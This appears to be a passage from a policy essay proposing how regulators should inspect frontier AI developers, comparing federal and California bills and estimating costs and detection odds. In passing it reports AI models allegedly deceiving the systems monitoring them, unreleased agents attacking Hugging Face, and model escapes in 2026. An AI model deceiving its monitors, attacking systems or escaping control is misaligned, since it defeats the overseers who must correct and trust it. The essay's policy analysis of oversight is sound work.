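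Unlike food, an AI model may also mislead the inspector. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models have tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, and SB 53 treats some such deception as a reportable incident. Even an honest company could therefore pass an inspection with a dangerous model. Inspectors would need to look at how models behave in everyday work as well as in formal tests.

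Many AI employees seem to want more oversight. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of two new California bills, lists staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who publicly welcomed at least one of the bills. Like the managers who complied out of duty, these employees may keep up safety work that nobody checks. But they may be a self-selected group, and they don't usually decide when to release a model. Still, an inspector with allies inside a company could probably learn more from talking to staff than from reading the company's reports.

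### A tentative inspection rate

Taken together, these points favour inspection that follows the development of each model instead of the calendar. A reasonable starting point would be:

| Check | When |
|---|---|
| Outside reviewers examine the test results and repeat some tests | Before wide internal use, and again before release |
| The company keeps tamper-resistant records of tests, incidents and monitoring | Continuously |
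| Inspectors arrive unannounced | About four times a year at each company |
| Inspectors return to check a serious problem | Within weeks |

The first check has to come before internal use because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

Reviewers don't need to repeat every test. In Gujarat, repeating one pollution reading in five helped make auditors much more honest. If reviewers choose one AI test in five at random, they have only a 20 percent chance of picking a particular false result. If a company has misreported five tests, the chance that they pick at least one is

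1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

and for ten tests it is about 89 percent. This assumes that repeating a test exposes a false result, which may not hold if results vary from one run to the next. Reviewers should also choose some tests of their own, since a company could prepare for a fixed list.

Continuous records make occasional visits much more effective. Suppose a company turns off some of its monitoring for a month. Inspectors who come at random four times a year, and can see only what is happening that day, have about a 29 percent chance of visiting during that month. If the computers keep a log that staff can't alter, the next visit can uncover the gap whenever it happened. Similar records probably explain why sulphur dioxide did not rise detectably at American coal plants during the government shutdown.

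Four visits a year is a judgement. It matches the rate for American underground mines, but nobody has shown that rate to be right even there. If inspectors making unannounced visits kept finding the logs accurate, a regulator could visit less often. The regulator should be slower to cut checks on new models, because a good result for one model is limited evidence about the next.

A regulator or another independent body should assign the reviewers, and their pay should come from a fund that all the companies contribute to. The Gujarat results support doing both together.

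California has begun to build some of the institutions this would take. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to journalist Khari Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. A registry helps a regulator find reviewers, but it doesn't stop companies from choosing their own.

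### How the new proposals compare

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). California legislators introduced several more bills on 7 December 2026. The main differences are:

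| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Evaluations by a new regulator | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A release rule can miss harm from internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
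| AB 1 (California) | State-assigned evaluators inside companies | Needs enough skilled evaluators |
| SB 27 (California) | Limits on the computing power used for AI research | Companies could disguise research as other work |

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, comes closest to what the evidence supports. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before both internal use and release (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and escapes like those of summer 2026 would now count as critical incidents. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

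Evaluators who work inside a company can attend a meeting or ask for a log without warning, so they could replace most unannounced visits. The bill's effect will depend on whether they can see raw test results, including bad ones, and on what happens when they find a problem. If the penalty for ignoring the evaluators stayed near $1 million, a company could treat it as a small cost of releasing a model early.

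The SAFE AI Act would also put evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. But most of the measures would not begin for 18 months, and a company that releases a new model every four months could release four in that time.

SB 27 is more ambitious. Mowshowitz describes limits on the share of computing power a company can use for AI research, minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before it can use a new model for AI research. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Rules like these need at least as much inspection as a safety framework does, because a company could relabel its research computing to appear to obey the limit, or break a moratorium with a hidden training run.

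Federal law could also remove the existing checks. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 would no longer apply wherever federal law overrode it. The three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, but if a different bill overrode those laws, researchers could directly test what AI companies do when a legal threat disappears. They could prepare now by recording what each company tests and publishes.

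### Cost, secrecy, capture and box-ticking

Inspectors' salaries would be a small part of the cost. Ten evaluators at each of twelve companies, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $60 million. That is about ten and a half hours' revenue for one company earning $50 billion a year. Delays could cost much more. On the earlier assumption, a week's delay costs such a company about $19 million, so four one-week reviews a year would cost it about $77 million. Evaluators could reduce the cost of delays by working alongside the company's own testers instead of starting when they finish. These costs would be a bigger burden for a smaller developer, which is a good reason to apply the strictest rules only to the largest companies, as AB 1 does.

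Secrecy is a more serious objection. A rival or a foreign government could bribe or hack anyone who can see a company's research methods or model weights. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence was also plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research might help others do the same. But this is a stronger argument against publishing evidence than against letting an inspector see it. Evaluators could read sensitive material on the company's own computers and publish only their conclusions. The law could also let a second official reviewer examine what the first one saw, so that the public doesn't have to rely on one person's word.

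People use "capture" for two worries about regulation. One is that large companies will support strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Mowshowitz argues that the California bills would instead put the leading companies at a disadvantage, because the main restrictions apply only to them. That argument is persuasive for limits on computing power but less certain for inspection, since a government evaluator's presence might reassure customers, which would benefit a large company.

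The other worry is that evaluators will come to see things the company's way, which is likely if they spend years in its office. Some will also hope to work there later. The pool of experts is small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how easily the same people could end up on both sides of an inspection, though they don't mean that anyone's advice was biased. Florida's restaurant inspectors found more violations at places that were new to them, so moving evaluators between companies every year or two would probably help. A waiting period before they could take a job at a company they had inspected would help too, though it might put off good candidates.

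The objection to outside audits with the most evidence is that they become box-ticking. Responsible Care's outside audits made no detectable difference to pollution, and Jensen Farms' auditor took off no points when the farm washed melons without disinfectant. Gallagher warns that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the framework is so easy to follow. She suggests borrowing from financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

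The American Enterprise Institute argues instead that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Detailed rules could go out of date within months, and a company might spend time on tests that no longer matter. But basic requirements, such as keeping honest records, testing before internal use and giving outsiders access to the results, are less likely to become outdated. Transparency also does little about incidents that companies don't disclose.

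A regulator could limit box-ticking by letting evaluators spend part of their time on a checklist and the rest looking for dangers it leaves out, and by requiring them to report whatever they find. An AI evaluator who finds a danger as obvious as the untreated wash water at Jensen Farms should be able to ask the regulator to hold the model back, even if the company has followed every rule in its framework.
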